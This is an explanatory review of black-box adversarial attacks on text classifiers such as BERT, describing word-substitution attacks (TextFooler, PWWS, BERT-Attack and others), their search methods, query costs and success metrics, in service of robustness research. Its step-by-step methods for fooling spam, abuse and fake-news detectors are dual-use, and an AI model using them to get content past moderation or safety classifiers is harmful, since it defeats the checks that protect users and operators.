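# Black-box adversarial attacks on text classifiers

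## What a black-box attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that flag abusive comments or separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to a text that makes the program assign the wrong category, although a person would still put the text in its original category. The attack is "black-box" if the attacker cannot see how the classifier works internally and has to rely on its answers or on another model used as a substitute.

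Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a film review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and researchers train further for particular tasks, correctly labels the review negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes BERT label it positive. A reader might be unsure which films the reviewer means, but would be unlikely to read the sentence as praise.

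### What the attacker can see

Most classifiers compute a score for every category, and the scores add up to 100%. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a widely shared software library for such attacks, shows a BERT classifier that scores "Perfect performance by the actor" as 99% positive. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", the classifier scores the sentence as 100% negative. Some services let outsiders see these scores and others don't, and attacks differ a great deal depending on whether the scores are visible.

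*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) distinguishes three black-box settings. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends a text to the classifier under attack (the victim model) and gets back a score for each category. Each such exchange is one query. The attacker can use the scores to tell whether a change helps, even while the label stays the same. For example, if a replacement word lowers the positive score from 99% to 80%, the attacker knows to keep it. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack for this setting. The attacker knows nothing about the model's design, parameters or training data, but can query it and read the scores.

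In a label-only attack, which many papers call "hard-label" or "decision-based", the victim model returns only the predicted category. The attacker in the example above would see "positive" before and after the replacement, and could not tell that it had helped. Maheshwary and colleagues consider this setting more realistic, arguing that real applications seldom reveal their scores, though this varies by service.

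In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't query the victim model while crafting the text. The attacker trains or borrows another classifier, called the surrogate model, finds texts that fool it, and then tries those texts on the victim. This keeps the crafting stage out of the victim's query log, but the attacker needs a surrogate, and training one often requires some knowledge of the victim's training data. The attack also works only if texts that fool the surrogate also fool a victim model of a different design.

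A white-box attacker, by contrast, has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how quickly the classifier's error would grow if each number in its input changed slightly. The attacker can use these gradients to find the words that matter to the classification without guessing or repeatedly querying the model.

### Why methods for images do not carry over

Most early research on adversarial attacks dealt with images, where gradients are the standard tool. An image attack typically changes many pixels by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explain why this fails for text. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a tiny amount. One workaround is to represent each word as a list of numbers (a word vector), shift the vectors, and then pick real words whose vectors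 are close by. But when every word is replaced by a neighbour, the text looks odd to readers and the sentences often become ungrammatical.

Any change to a text is also visible. In one of Alzantot and colleagues' examples, a review describes terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors, and their classifier labels it negative with 78.0% confidence. Their attack replaces each "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labels the review positive with 59.8% confidence. The review is still scathing, but a reader can see all five changes in a side-by-side comparison, and few people would write "the one part I regarded slightly funny".

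So text attacks need some other standard for an acceptable change, and it is not obvious what it should be. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who changes "she" to "he" to mislead a program that identifies gender. The attack is invalid because the correct answer changes along with the program's output. Preserving the meaning is not always enough. In their paper on reevaluating adversarial examples, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense of a passage but may change its correct label.

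An altered text is valid if human readers still give it its original label, and natural if they think a person wrote it. A text can have either property without the other, and the share of attacks that count as successes depends on how strictly the researcher requires both.

### The four parts of an attack

In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues break every attack into four parts, and they sort 16 published attacks in this way.

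- The goal is the condition that ends the attack. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack demands a particular one. With two categories the two come to the same thing.
- The transformation produces possible changes, for instance by listing synonyms for a word.
- The constraints are tests that an altered text must pass in order to count.
- The search method decides which changes to try, and in what order.

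The attacker starts with a text x that the classifier F labels correctly and looks for an altered text x′. The goal is a yes-or-no function G(F, x′), and each constraint is a yes-or-no function C(x, x′) that compares the altered text with the original. The attack succeeds if it finds an x′ for which G and every C return yes. Only G depends on the classifier. The researcher chooses the constraints, and loosening them makes success easier without improving the search.

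Constraints come in four broad types, which Morris and colleagues illustrate in the reevaluation paper with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks a constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks one on grammar. A version full of stray letters and digits breaks a limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" meets these three constraints but breaks the fourth, because it would make a reader suspicious. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's purpose. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, whereas people who share an illegally copied document know that someone has altered it and do not mind.

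TextFooler's goal, for example, is to make the classifier give any wrong label. Its transformation proposes up to 50 near-synonyms for a word. Its constraints require the new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and the whole sentence to stay similar to the original. Its search method ranks the words by their influence on the classifier's score and replaces them one at a time, most influential first. Another attack might change only the search method. Attacks need some search of this kind because the number of possible altered texts grows exponentially with the length of the text.

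### Where the replacement words come from

A word's candidate set consists of the original word and the replacements that an attack allows for it. Researchers mostly fill this set from one of four sources, which differ in the number and quality of candidates they supply.

WordNet is a dictionary database in which lexicographers grouped English words by meaning, such as "movie" with "film". Its synonyms are usually sound, but it has few of them and none for many words. Zang and colleagues found no synonym in WordNet for "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped". Their WordNet method found little more than three substitutes per word on average across three datasets.

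Word vectors supply as many candidates as the attacker wants. A program derives them from the contexts in which words appear, so words with similar contexts end up close together. The trouble is that opposites also appear in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". They corrected this by adjusting existing vectors to minimise a sum of three penalties. With d for the distance between two words (one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors), the penalties are:

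- for each known pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two words apart until their vectors are at right angles;
- for each known pair of synonyms, d itself, which pulls them together;
- for each pair of words that were neighbours to begin with, any increase in d, which keeps the rest of the vocabulary roughly in place.

After the adjustment, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms were gone, but "afford" is a verb, which is one reason attacks also check the part of speech. The neighbours of "British" now included "London" and "BBC", which are not synonyms. Several of the best-known attacks, including TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, take their candidates from vectors adjusted this way.

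HowNet is a database that describes English and Chinese words using combinations of about 2,000 basic units of meaning, which linguists call sememes. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. For "pie" this gave "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "cake", "pizza" and dozens more, and words had an average of 11 to 14 substitutes, depending on the dataset. They consider many of these appropriate. That is reasonable if the classifier judges sentiment, because replacing one food with another usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but not if it sorts recipes.

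Masked language models such as BERT predict a missing word from the words around it. An attacker blanks out a word and takes the model's guesses as candidate replacements. These tend to fit the sentence well, but they may not mean the same as the original word. For example, "superb" and "dreadful" both fit "the acting was ___". Attacks that use these models therefore rely heavily on a further check that the replacement preserves the meaning.

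Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, or substitute a character that looks the same, to try to stop the classifier from recognising a word that a person can still read easily. Zang and colleagues object that such misspellings look unnatural and are easy to defend against. Other attacks rewrite the whole sentence. Morris and colleagues point out that a paraphrase preserves meaning by definition, while Zang and colleagues warn that the rewritten sentences are not guaranteed to keep their label. Both are right, since paraphrasing programs do not always produce true paraphrases. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey organised around the same four parts, covers only changes to individual words and characters, on the grounds that these attacks are the most common.

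### How researchers measure success

Suppose a researcher takes 100 reviews of 20 words each, and the classifier labels 90 of them correctly. The attack skips the other 10, which the classifier already gets wrong. For 72 of the 90, the attack finds an altered text that passes the constraints and that the classifier mislabels.

The attack success rate is 72 out of 90, or 80%. The accuracy after attack is the share of all 100 reviews that the classifier still labels correctly, which is 18%. If the 72 successful texts differ from their originals by three words on average, the modification rate is 3 out of 20 words, or 15%. If the attack sent 9,000 queries for the 90 reviews, it averaged 100 queries per review. The similarity score comes from a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a vector. It is the cosine of the angle between the original and altered texts' vectors, and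 a score of 1 means the encoder detects no difference between the texts.

None of these figures involves a human reader. Suppose readers give only 54 of the 72 successful texts their original label. Validity is then 75%, and the attack has really succeeded on 54 of the 90 reviews, or 60%.

Published results should be read with care for the same reason. Jin and colleagues report accuracy after attack. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, which is an attack success rate of (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or about 87%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per review, and the average similarity score was 0.65. On much longer reviews the similarity score was 0.86, partly because the attack had to change only 6.1% of the words. Results also depend on the limit researchers set on changes. Alzantot and colleagues count an attack on a film review as a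 failure if it alters more than 20% of the words, and they note that a higher limit would produce more successes but worse texts.

### Datasets and victim models

Most of the papers use the same few datasets. The last two in the table below are for textual entailment, where the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Attackers usually alter only the second sentence of the pair.

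| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Categories | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 2 | 20 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 2 | 17 |
| IMDB | Whether a full film review is positive | 2 | 215 |
| Yelp | Whether a customer review is positive | 2 | 152 |
| AG News | The topic of a news item | 4 | 43 |
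| Yahoo Answers | The topic of a question and its answer | 10 | 150 |
| Fake News | Whether a news article is fake | 2 | 885 |
| SNLI | How two sentences based on image captions relate | 3 | 8 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences from varied sources relate | 3 | about 10 |

A longer text gives the attacker more words to choose from, and each replacement changes a smaller share of the text. In an eight-word sentence, replacing one word changes an eighth of the text.

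Researchers also tend to attack the same few victim models. WordCNN is a neural network that scans a text in windows of three to five words. WordLSTM processes the words in sequence and carries information forward from one to the next. The version of BERT that most of these papers attack has 110 million parameters and learned from a large body of general text before it was trained on the task. For entailment, researchers also attack two specialised networks, InferSent and ESIM. All of these designs date from 2018 or earlier and are tiny compared with the language models of 2026, so a success rate against them is weak evidence of how a current model would fare.

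### Kinds of evidence

Most published success rates come from the people who designed the attack. These rates show that an attack works under its designers' own conditions, but they are a poor guide to which attack is better. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) observe in *Searching for a Search Method* that papers proposing a new search method often also change the allowed replacements or the constraints. A higher success rate may then reflect a better search or a looser definition of an acceptable text. Controlled comparisons hold the replacements and constraints fixed and vary only the search method.

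Even a well-controlled comparison relies on automatic checks of meaning and grammar, and only studies with human readers can establish whether the altered texts are valid and natural. Tests on commercial services and misinformation detectors show whether attacks developed on MR and IMDB also work on systems that someone might have a reason to fool. Theoretical results describe how hard the search is in principle and when a simple search method can be expected to come close to the best possible one.

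## The attack as a search problem: what theory shows

Once an attacker has settled on the allowed replacements and the constraints, the remaining task is to find a text that fools the victim model, preferably with few changes. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, write this as an optimisation problem. Given a text s that the classifier labels correctly, the attacker looks for the altered text s′ that solves:

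minimise d(s, s′) subject to L(s′) ≥ 0

Here d is the number of words that differ between the two texts. L is the highest score of any wrong category minus the score of the correct one, so it is negative when the classifier is right.

A classifier that sorts news items into four topics might score a sports item as 40% sport and 20% for each other topic. L is then 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, and the label is still correct. If the classifier instead scores the item as 40% sport and 45% business, L is +0.05 and the attack has succeeded. The sport score is the same in both cases, so it alone doesn't show how close the attacker is to success. Many attacks are nevertheless designed to maximise one minus the correct category's score. With two categories, the choice between this measure and L makes no difference, because each category's score determines the other.

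Lee and colleagues first raise L until it reaches zero, then look for a text with fewer changes that still fools the classifier. An attack that stops at its first success skips this second step and may change more words than necessary.

### The size of the search space

If a text has W words and each word has T substitutes, the attacker has T + 1 options at every position, including the original word. Yoo and colleagues put the number of altered texts at (T + 1)^W − 1. For a 20-word review with ten substitutes per word, that is about 6.7 × 10^20. An attacker sending 1,000 queries a second would take about 21 billion years to try them all. Constraints reduce the number, but even two substitutes per word would leave about 3.5 billion altered texts.

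The space is much smaller if the attacker changes only a few words. The same review has 200 variants with one word changed and 19,000 with two, so an attacker with a large query budget could try them all. Allowing a third change adds 1.14 million more.

Many attacks avoid this growth by visiting each word once and fixing its replacement before moving on. Lee and colleagues calculate that such a greedy attack can reach at most the sum of the candidate-set sizes, minus the number of words W, plus 1 texts. In the 20-word review, each candidate set holds 11 words (the original and ten substitutes), which gives 220 − 20 + 1 = 201 texts: the original and ten variants at each of the 20 positions. The classifier's answers determine which 201 texts these are, because each replacement the attacker keeps carries over into the next text. The small number of texts makes a greedy attack practical, but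 the attack can miss a successful text that is not among them.

### A three-word example

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a review positive, and an attacker may change any or all of three words, A, B and C, which have one substitute each. The attacker can produce 2^3 − 1 = 7 altered texts.

| Words changed | Probability of "positive" | L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| A | 0.93 | −0.86 |
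| B | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| C | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| A and C | 0.85 | −0.70 |
| B and C | 0.84 | −0.68 |
| A and B | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| A, B and C | 0.35 | +0.30 |

A word-by-word search that keeps only improvements rejects A and B, because each alone makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. It keeps C, which lowers that label's probability to 0.80. Adding A or B to C raises the probability again, so the search stops at 0.80 and fails, regardless of the order in which it visits the words. Yet two of the seven altered texts succeed, including the one that changes only A and B, which solves the formal problem.

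Changes A and B work only in combination, which can happen when a classifier responds to a phrase rather than to each word separately. A search that allows temporary setbacks can still succeed. If it always made the best remaining change, even one that set the attack back, it would change C, then B, then A, and succeed with three changes. Beam search, which keeps several texts at each step, would need only two changes here. If it kept two texts, it would keep the one with C changed and the one with B changed, then change A in the second.

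### When greedy search comes close to the best

Greedy search has a guarantee if the gain from changing a word never grows as the attacker changes more of the others. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, or diminishing returns. To state it exactly, let g(S) be the highest score for the wrong category that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function g is submodular if, for any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any word w outside Y:

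g(X ∪ {w}) − g(X) ≥ g(Y ∪ {w}) − g(Y)

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei et al., 2018) applies a classical result about submodular functions to text attacks. If g is submodular and never falls as S grows, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of words. The second condition holds by definition because the attacker can always leave a word in S unchanged.

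The 63% figure follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the attacker may change m words, and the best choice of m words would raise the score by G. If returns diminish, then at each step at least one of those words would close at least 1/m of the gap between the gain so far and G. Greedy search picks the word with the largest gain, so it closes at least as much. After m steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m × G, which is always less than G/e, or about 37% of G. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 63% of G.

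The three-word example breaks the condition. Allowing the attacker to change A alone gains nothing, because leaving it unchanged is better. But if the attacker may already change B, adding A raises the best score for "negative" from 0.10 to 0.60, so the gain from A grows from 0 to 0.50. A greedy search limited to two words picks C first, gains 0.10, and then finds no second word that helps, so it achieves only 20% of the best possible gain.

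Even where the guarantee holds, the attack can fail. Suppose the best three changes would raise the wrong category's score from 0.10 to 0.60. With m = 3, the bound guarantees a score of only about 0.45, so in a two-category task the label might not change.

### Which classifiers meet the conditions

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified kinds of neural network. The first is a convolutional network, the family to which WordCNN belongs. The proof requires that:

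- the network has no dropout (a training technique that randomly switches off parts of it) and no softmax (the final step that turns raw scores into percentages);
- the windows of words that the network scans do not overlap;
- the weights that connect its filters, or pattern detectors, to the output are not negative;
- the attacker uses only substitutes that raise the filters' responses.

The second is a recurrent network, the type that includes WordLSTM. It must have a single hidden unit, so it carries only one number forward from word to word. Its weights must be positive, and its activation function, which converts each unit's input into its output, must be non-decreasing and concave (it may flatten out but never steepen).

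Classifiers used in practice do not fit this description. WordCNN normally moves its window one word at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap, and training produces negative as well as positive weights. Recurrent networks typically carry hundreds of numbers forward, and the common activation functions are not concave everywhere. Neither theorem covers BERT, which has a different design.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, tested whether diminishing returns hold for a BERT classifier trained on IMDB reviews and found a counterexample. In one sentence, substituting "get" raised the probability of "negative" by 2.92 millionths. With "cinema" already substituted for another word, the same change raised it by 4.77 millionths, 63% more. This is a single case in which all the probabilities are below 0.004%, so it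 is little evidence of how often greedy search fails.

Liu and colleagues respond with a search that can revise its choices. At each step it considers adding a replacement, restoring an original word or exchanging one replacement for another, and it makes whichever change helps most. It stops when no change helps. They report that greedy search, which only adds replacements, consistently succeeded less often.

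If returns diminish, their method reaches at least a third of the best possible score, and at least half if some word has three or more substitutes. They also prove a bound for classifiers that violate this condition, with a correction for how badly they violate it. The correction can be larger than the score itself, and in the three-word example it makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. The three moves also get stuck at C in that example, since restoring the original word or exchanging C for A or B lowers the score. The method still succeeds because it ends by comparing its answer with the text that makes the opposite choice for every word. Here that text has A and B changed, which is a successful attack. This check fails if the opposite choice would put two substitutes in the same place, as it usually would when words have many substitutes.

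### How many queries each search needs

Yoo and colleagues give formulas for how the number of queries each search method needs grows with the length of the text and the number of substitutes. The table applies these formulas with ten substitutes per word. For the two methods that maintain a population of altered texts, it uses their settings of 60 texts (p) and at most 20 rounds (g).

| Search method | Order of queries | 20-word text | 200-word text |
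|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word importance ranking | W × T | 200 | 2,000 |
| Greedy over all remaining words | W² × T | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Beam search keeping b = 8 texts | b × W² × T | 32,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 240,000 | 2,400,000 |

With word importance ranking, the attacker ranks the words once and then tries the T substitutes for each in that order. Greedy search without a ranking tries every substitute at every remaining position before making each change, and may need as many rounds as there are words. Beam search does this for each text it keeps. In each round, the genetic algorithm tries the substitutes for one randomly chosen word in each member of its population, so its maximum number of queries does not depend on the length of the text. Particle swarm search tries the substitutes at every position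 in each member.

These figures show how the number of queries grows rather than how many to expect, because they leave out constant factors and an attack stops as soon as it succeeds. The ranking adds one query per word, which brings the first figure to 220. Full greedy search changes each word at most once, so it needs at most 2,100 queries for the 20-word text, about half the figure in the table. The search by Liu and colleagues needs on the order of W × T / ε queries, where ε is the smallest improvement it accepts. If ε is 0.01, it takes at most 100 steps of roughly 200 queries each on the 20-word text.

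On long texts, ranking the words itself takes many queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) examines an alternative that removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal hurts the classifier's score more, and splits it again. In a 215-word review, this finds an influential word in about 16 queries instead of 215. But it can discard the half that contains the most important word, and it has to search again for each additional word.

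Repeated halving saved queries on the first word but not over the whole attack. On IMDB reviews, successful attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, took an average of 484 queries with halving and 425 with the ordinary word-by-word method. Halving also changed more of the text, 9% compared with 7%. Belde and colleagues reduced the average to 362 queries, with almost the same success rate, by first finding the most influential sentence and then testing words within it. The gain nearly disappeared against Llama 3, a larger language model from Meta, where the variant that used the fewest queries needed 415, compared with 430 for the ordinary method.

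### Why seeing only the label makes the search harder

All of these methods rely on small changes in the score, which are not available in a label-only attack. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which studies images, writes the label-only case by replacing the predicted category's score with 1 and every other score with 0. L can then take only two values, −1 while the label is correct and +1 once it is wrong.

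In the three-word example, the original text and five of the altered texts all have L = −1. An attacker who tries A, B and C separately gets the same answer three times and cannot rank them. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, plot L for a small neural network. With scores, L is a continuous surface that an attacker can climb. With labels alone, it is a step function, with flat areas separated by sudden jumps, so an attacker usually learns nothing from a small change to the input.

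The distinction between the two settings also depends on how precisely a service reports its scores. In the BERT example from Liu and colleagues, a service that rounded probabilities to two decimal places would return 0.00 for "negative" every time. The attacker would have scores but could not use them to compare the changes.

An attacker can avoid the problem by starting from a text that the classifier already gets wrong and working back towards the original. The attacker can then minimise the number of changed words, which can be counted without any scores. In the example, an attacker who begins with all three words changed can restore C and keep the wrong label, but restoring A or B as well would bring back the correct one. The attacker ends with A and B changed, the solution that the word-by-word search missed even with access to the scores. This method needs a misclassified text to start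 from, which is harder to find when such texts are rare.

### What the theory leaves open

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best altered text is NP-hard for classifiers in general, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the length of the text. This result concerns the worst case, such as a classifier that returns 0.90 for every altered text except one, which leaves the attacker no better option than trying them one by one. Real classifiers can be far easier to search, as TextFooler's results on short film reviews show.

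The guarantees for greedy search have the opposite limitation, since they apply to networks much simpler than the ones people use. Neither kind of result predicts how often words in a trained classifier interact as A and B do, or how many successful texts a greedy attack will miss, so both quantities have to be measured in experiments on actual models.

The formal problem also takes the candidate sets as given. If the set for "superb" includes "dreadful", and that one substitution flips the label, it is an ideal solution under the formula.

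## Replacing words one at a time, guided by the classifier's scores

The most common score-based attacks use greedy search with word importance ranking. The attacker sorts the words by how much each contributes to the classifier's decision. Starting at the top of the list, the attacker replaces each word with the candidate that most lowers the classifier's score for the original label, and stops when the label changes or the list runs out. Because this search picks one replacement at a time, it can miss changes that only work together.

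DeepWordBug, PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack, all published between 2018 and 2020, made this scheme standard. They differ in how they rank words and where they get replacements. Later papers still use them for comparison, but the success rates first reported for the attacks come from tests on classifiers of that period and are now mainly of historical interest.

### DeepWordBug and PWWS

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It ranks the words in a text by importance and makes small spelling changes to the most important ones. A classifier with a fixed vocabulary usually cannot recognise a misspelled word, so the change effectively deletes the word for the classifier but leaves it readable to people. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) explain in *Improved and Efficient Text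 Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information* that the ranking takes word order into account by combining the classifier's probabilities at the word's position when reading forwards and backwards.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets, including sentiment and spam detection. It reduced accuracy by 68% on average for a WordLSTM and by 48% for a convolutional network that reads individual characters. The convolutional network may have lost less accuracy because it does not depend on a fixed vocabulary. In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) object that nearly all the changes are misspellings, and that too many of them can destroy the meaning of the text.

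PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. A word's saliency is how much the correct category's score falls when a placeholder for an unknown word replaces it. Its gain is the largest fall that any of its synonyms causes. PWWS rescales the saliencies and ranks words by saliency times gain, because an important word is of little use to the attacker if it has no effective synonym. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.40 and a gain of 0.05, and another has a saliency of 0.20 and a gain of 0.25. PWWS changes the second word first, whereas a ranking by saliency alone would start with the first.

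Ren and colleagues report that PWWS reduced the accuracy of convolutional and LSTM classifiers on three datasets more than the attacks they compared it with, while changing few words. But PWWS needs many queries, because the attacker has to try every synonym of every word just to produce the ranking. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi later ran PWWS against BERT in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021). It succeeded on 97.5% of IMDB reviews with an average of 1,584 queries, and on 93.8% of Yelp reviews with an average of 1,014.

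### TextFooler, query by query

TextFooler needs fewer queries to rank words. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct category falls. If the deletion changes the label, the attacker adds the rise in the new category's score. For example, if a deletion takes a review from 95% positive to 70% negative, the word's importance is (0.95 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.05) = 1.30.

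Suppose the review is "A slow start but a truly superb ending" and the classifier scores it 95% positive. Getting that score takes one query, and deleting each of the eight words takes eight more. These scores are invented for illustration:

| Word deleted | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| start | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| but | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.95 | 0.00 |
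| truly | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| superb | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| ending | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The attacker has now used nine queries and has not yet tried a replacement. TextFooler then drops common function words from the list, since replacing them tends to break the grammar. This removes "A", "but" and "a", although the attacker has already used a query on each. The remaining words, in order, are "superb", "ending", "truly", "start" and "slow".

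For "superb", the attacker collects up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the vector for "superb". The attacker then discards any that are a different part of speech, such as "excellence", and any that make the whole sentence too different from the original according to a sentence encoder. Both checks run on the attacker's computer and need no queries. Suppose four words remain, and the classifier scores the review 0.94 with "excellent", 0.93 with "wonderful", 0.86 with "terrific" and 0.72 with "splendid". The label is still positive with all four, so the attacker keeps "splendid", the word with the lowest score. The attack has now used 13 queries.

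For "ending", suppose three candidate words remain. The score falls to 0.63 with "finale", 0.46 with "conclusion" and 0.38 with "termination". The last two change the label, so TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closer to the original, even if the other lowers the score further. The result is "A slow start but a truly splendid conclusion", which the classifier labels negative. The attack took 16 queries, nine of them before the first replacement, and changed a quarter of the words.

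In practice, replacements account for most of the queries because words can have many more candidates than in this example. Jin and colleagues report an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, and ranking a review of average length takes about 215 of them. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on these reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. It was more effective against WordCNN, reducing accuracy from 89.2% to zero with 524 queries per review, so ranking made up about 40% of them.

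To test whether the ranking matters, Jin and colleagues replaced words in random order while changing the same share of each text. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3% under the random attack and 11.5% under the ranked one. On AG News, it was 80.8% and 12.5%. Both attacks used the same victim model and replacement procedure, so the gap is good evidence that TextFooler's ranking finds words that matter.

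Removing TextFooler's sentence-encoder check lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 6.2% and reduced the number of queries from 166 to 131. But the replacements got worse. In a phrase comparing a film to "a south of the border melrose place", the full attack changed "place" to "spot", while the version without the check changed it to "mise". The check reduces such errors but does not prevent them all. With it in place, TextFooler still changed "shows" to "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

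Jin and colleagues say the check compares the altered text with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the text as it stood before the latest replacement. Under the pseudocode, a series of small changes could each pass even if the final text differs greatly from the original. In later experiments, TextFooler's success rate depended heavily on how strict this check was.

### BAE and BERT-Attack

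Word vectors give the same near-synonyms for a word in every context, so an attack can replace "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about money. Two attacks from 2020 instead use a masked language model to find words that fit the context. *BAE* ("BERT-based adversarial examples"; Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) can also insert new words next to existing ones. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to generate replacements that fool classifiers built on BERT and other neural networks.

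Both attacks still rank the words and then replace them. According to Hossam and colleagues, both succeed more often than TextFooler and use fewer queries. Li and colleagues report that BERT-Attack changes fewer words than earlier attacks. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, cite its figures as 4.4% of the words in IMDB reviews and 15.4% in AG News items. TextFooler changed 6.1% and 22.0% against BERT.

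It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the language model. Belde and colleagues attacked DistilBERT on IMDB reviews twice with the same word-by-word ranking, taking replacements from WordNet in one run and from BERT in the other. The classifier's accuracy fell to 1.2% with WordNet and 1.4% with BERT, and successful attacks took 425 and 422 queries, respectively. The test covers one classifier and at most five BERT suggestions per word, but it provides no evidence that a language model makes this kind of attack stronger. A language model's suggestions might still read better, which these figures do not measure.

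### Learning which words matter

Sending many queries costs money and can attract attention. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) estimates from Google's prices at the time that an attack needing 1,000 queries of 500 characters each would cost $0.50 to $1 per successful text. That is cheap for one review but adds up over thousands. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to rank words without testing each one on the victim classifier.

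Maheshwary and colleagues combine two estimates of a word's importance. One is the word's attention weight in a separate neural network, a number showing how heavily that network relies on the word. The attacker trains this network on different data from the victim's, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on an IMDB classifier. The network weighs all the words in one pass, without querying the victim.

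The other estimate measures how much a synonym could change the score, as PWWS does, but without trying every synonym. It relies on locality-sensitive hashing, a technique for grouping similar vectors:

1. The attacker substitutes each synonym of a word in turn, discards the texts that break the constraints, and converts the rest into vectors with a sentence encoder.
2. The attacker draws five random vectors and records, for each text, whether its vector makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with each of them. The five yes-or-no answers place the text in one of 32 groups. Two texts whose vectors are 10 degrees apart land in the same group about 75% of the time.
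3. The attacker repeats the grouping 15 times with new random vectors and keeps the version with the fewest groups.
4. The attacker sends one text from each group to the victim. The largest fall in the score becomes the estimate for that word.

If a word has 12 synonyms that fall into three groups, the attacker sends three queries instead of 12. The method ranks words by the resulting estimate multiplied by the attention weight, then replaces them in that order as usual.

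With the same allowed replacements as PWWS, the method used 62% to 74% fewer queries across three datasets and two victim models, and its success rate was at most 1.7 percentage points lower. Compared with TextFooler, whose ranking already takes only one query per word, it used 12% to 39% fewer queries, although Maheshwary and colleagues claim a reduction of at least 33%. Their headline average reduction of 75% also includes comparisons with a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm, both of which use thousands of queries.

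Using fewer queries matters most when the limit is tight. With at most 1,000 queries per text, the method fooled BERT on at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best competing search did. PWWS would often reach that limit before it finished ranking the words.

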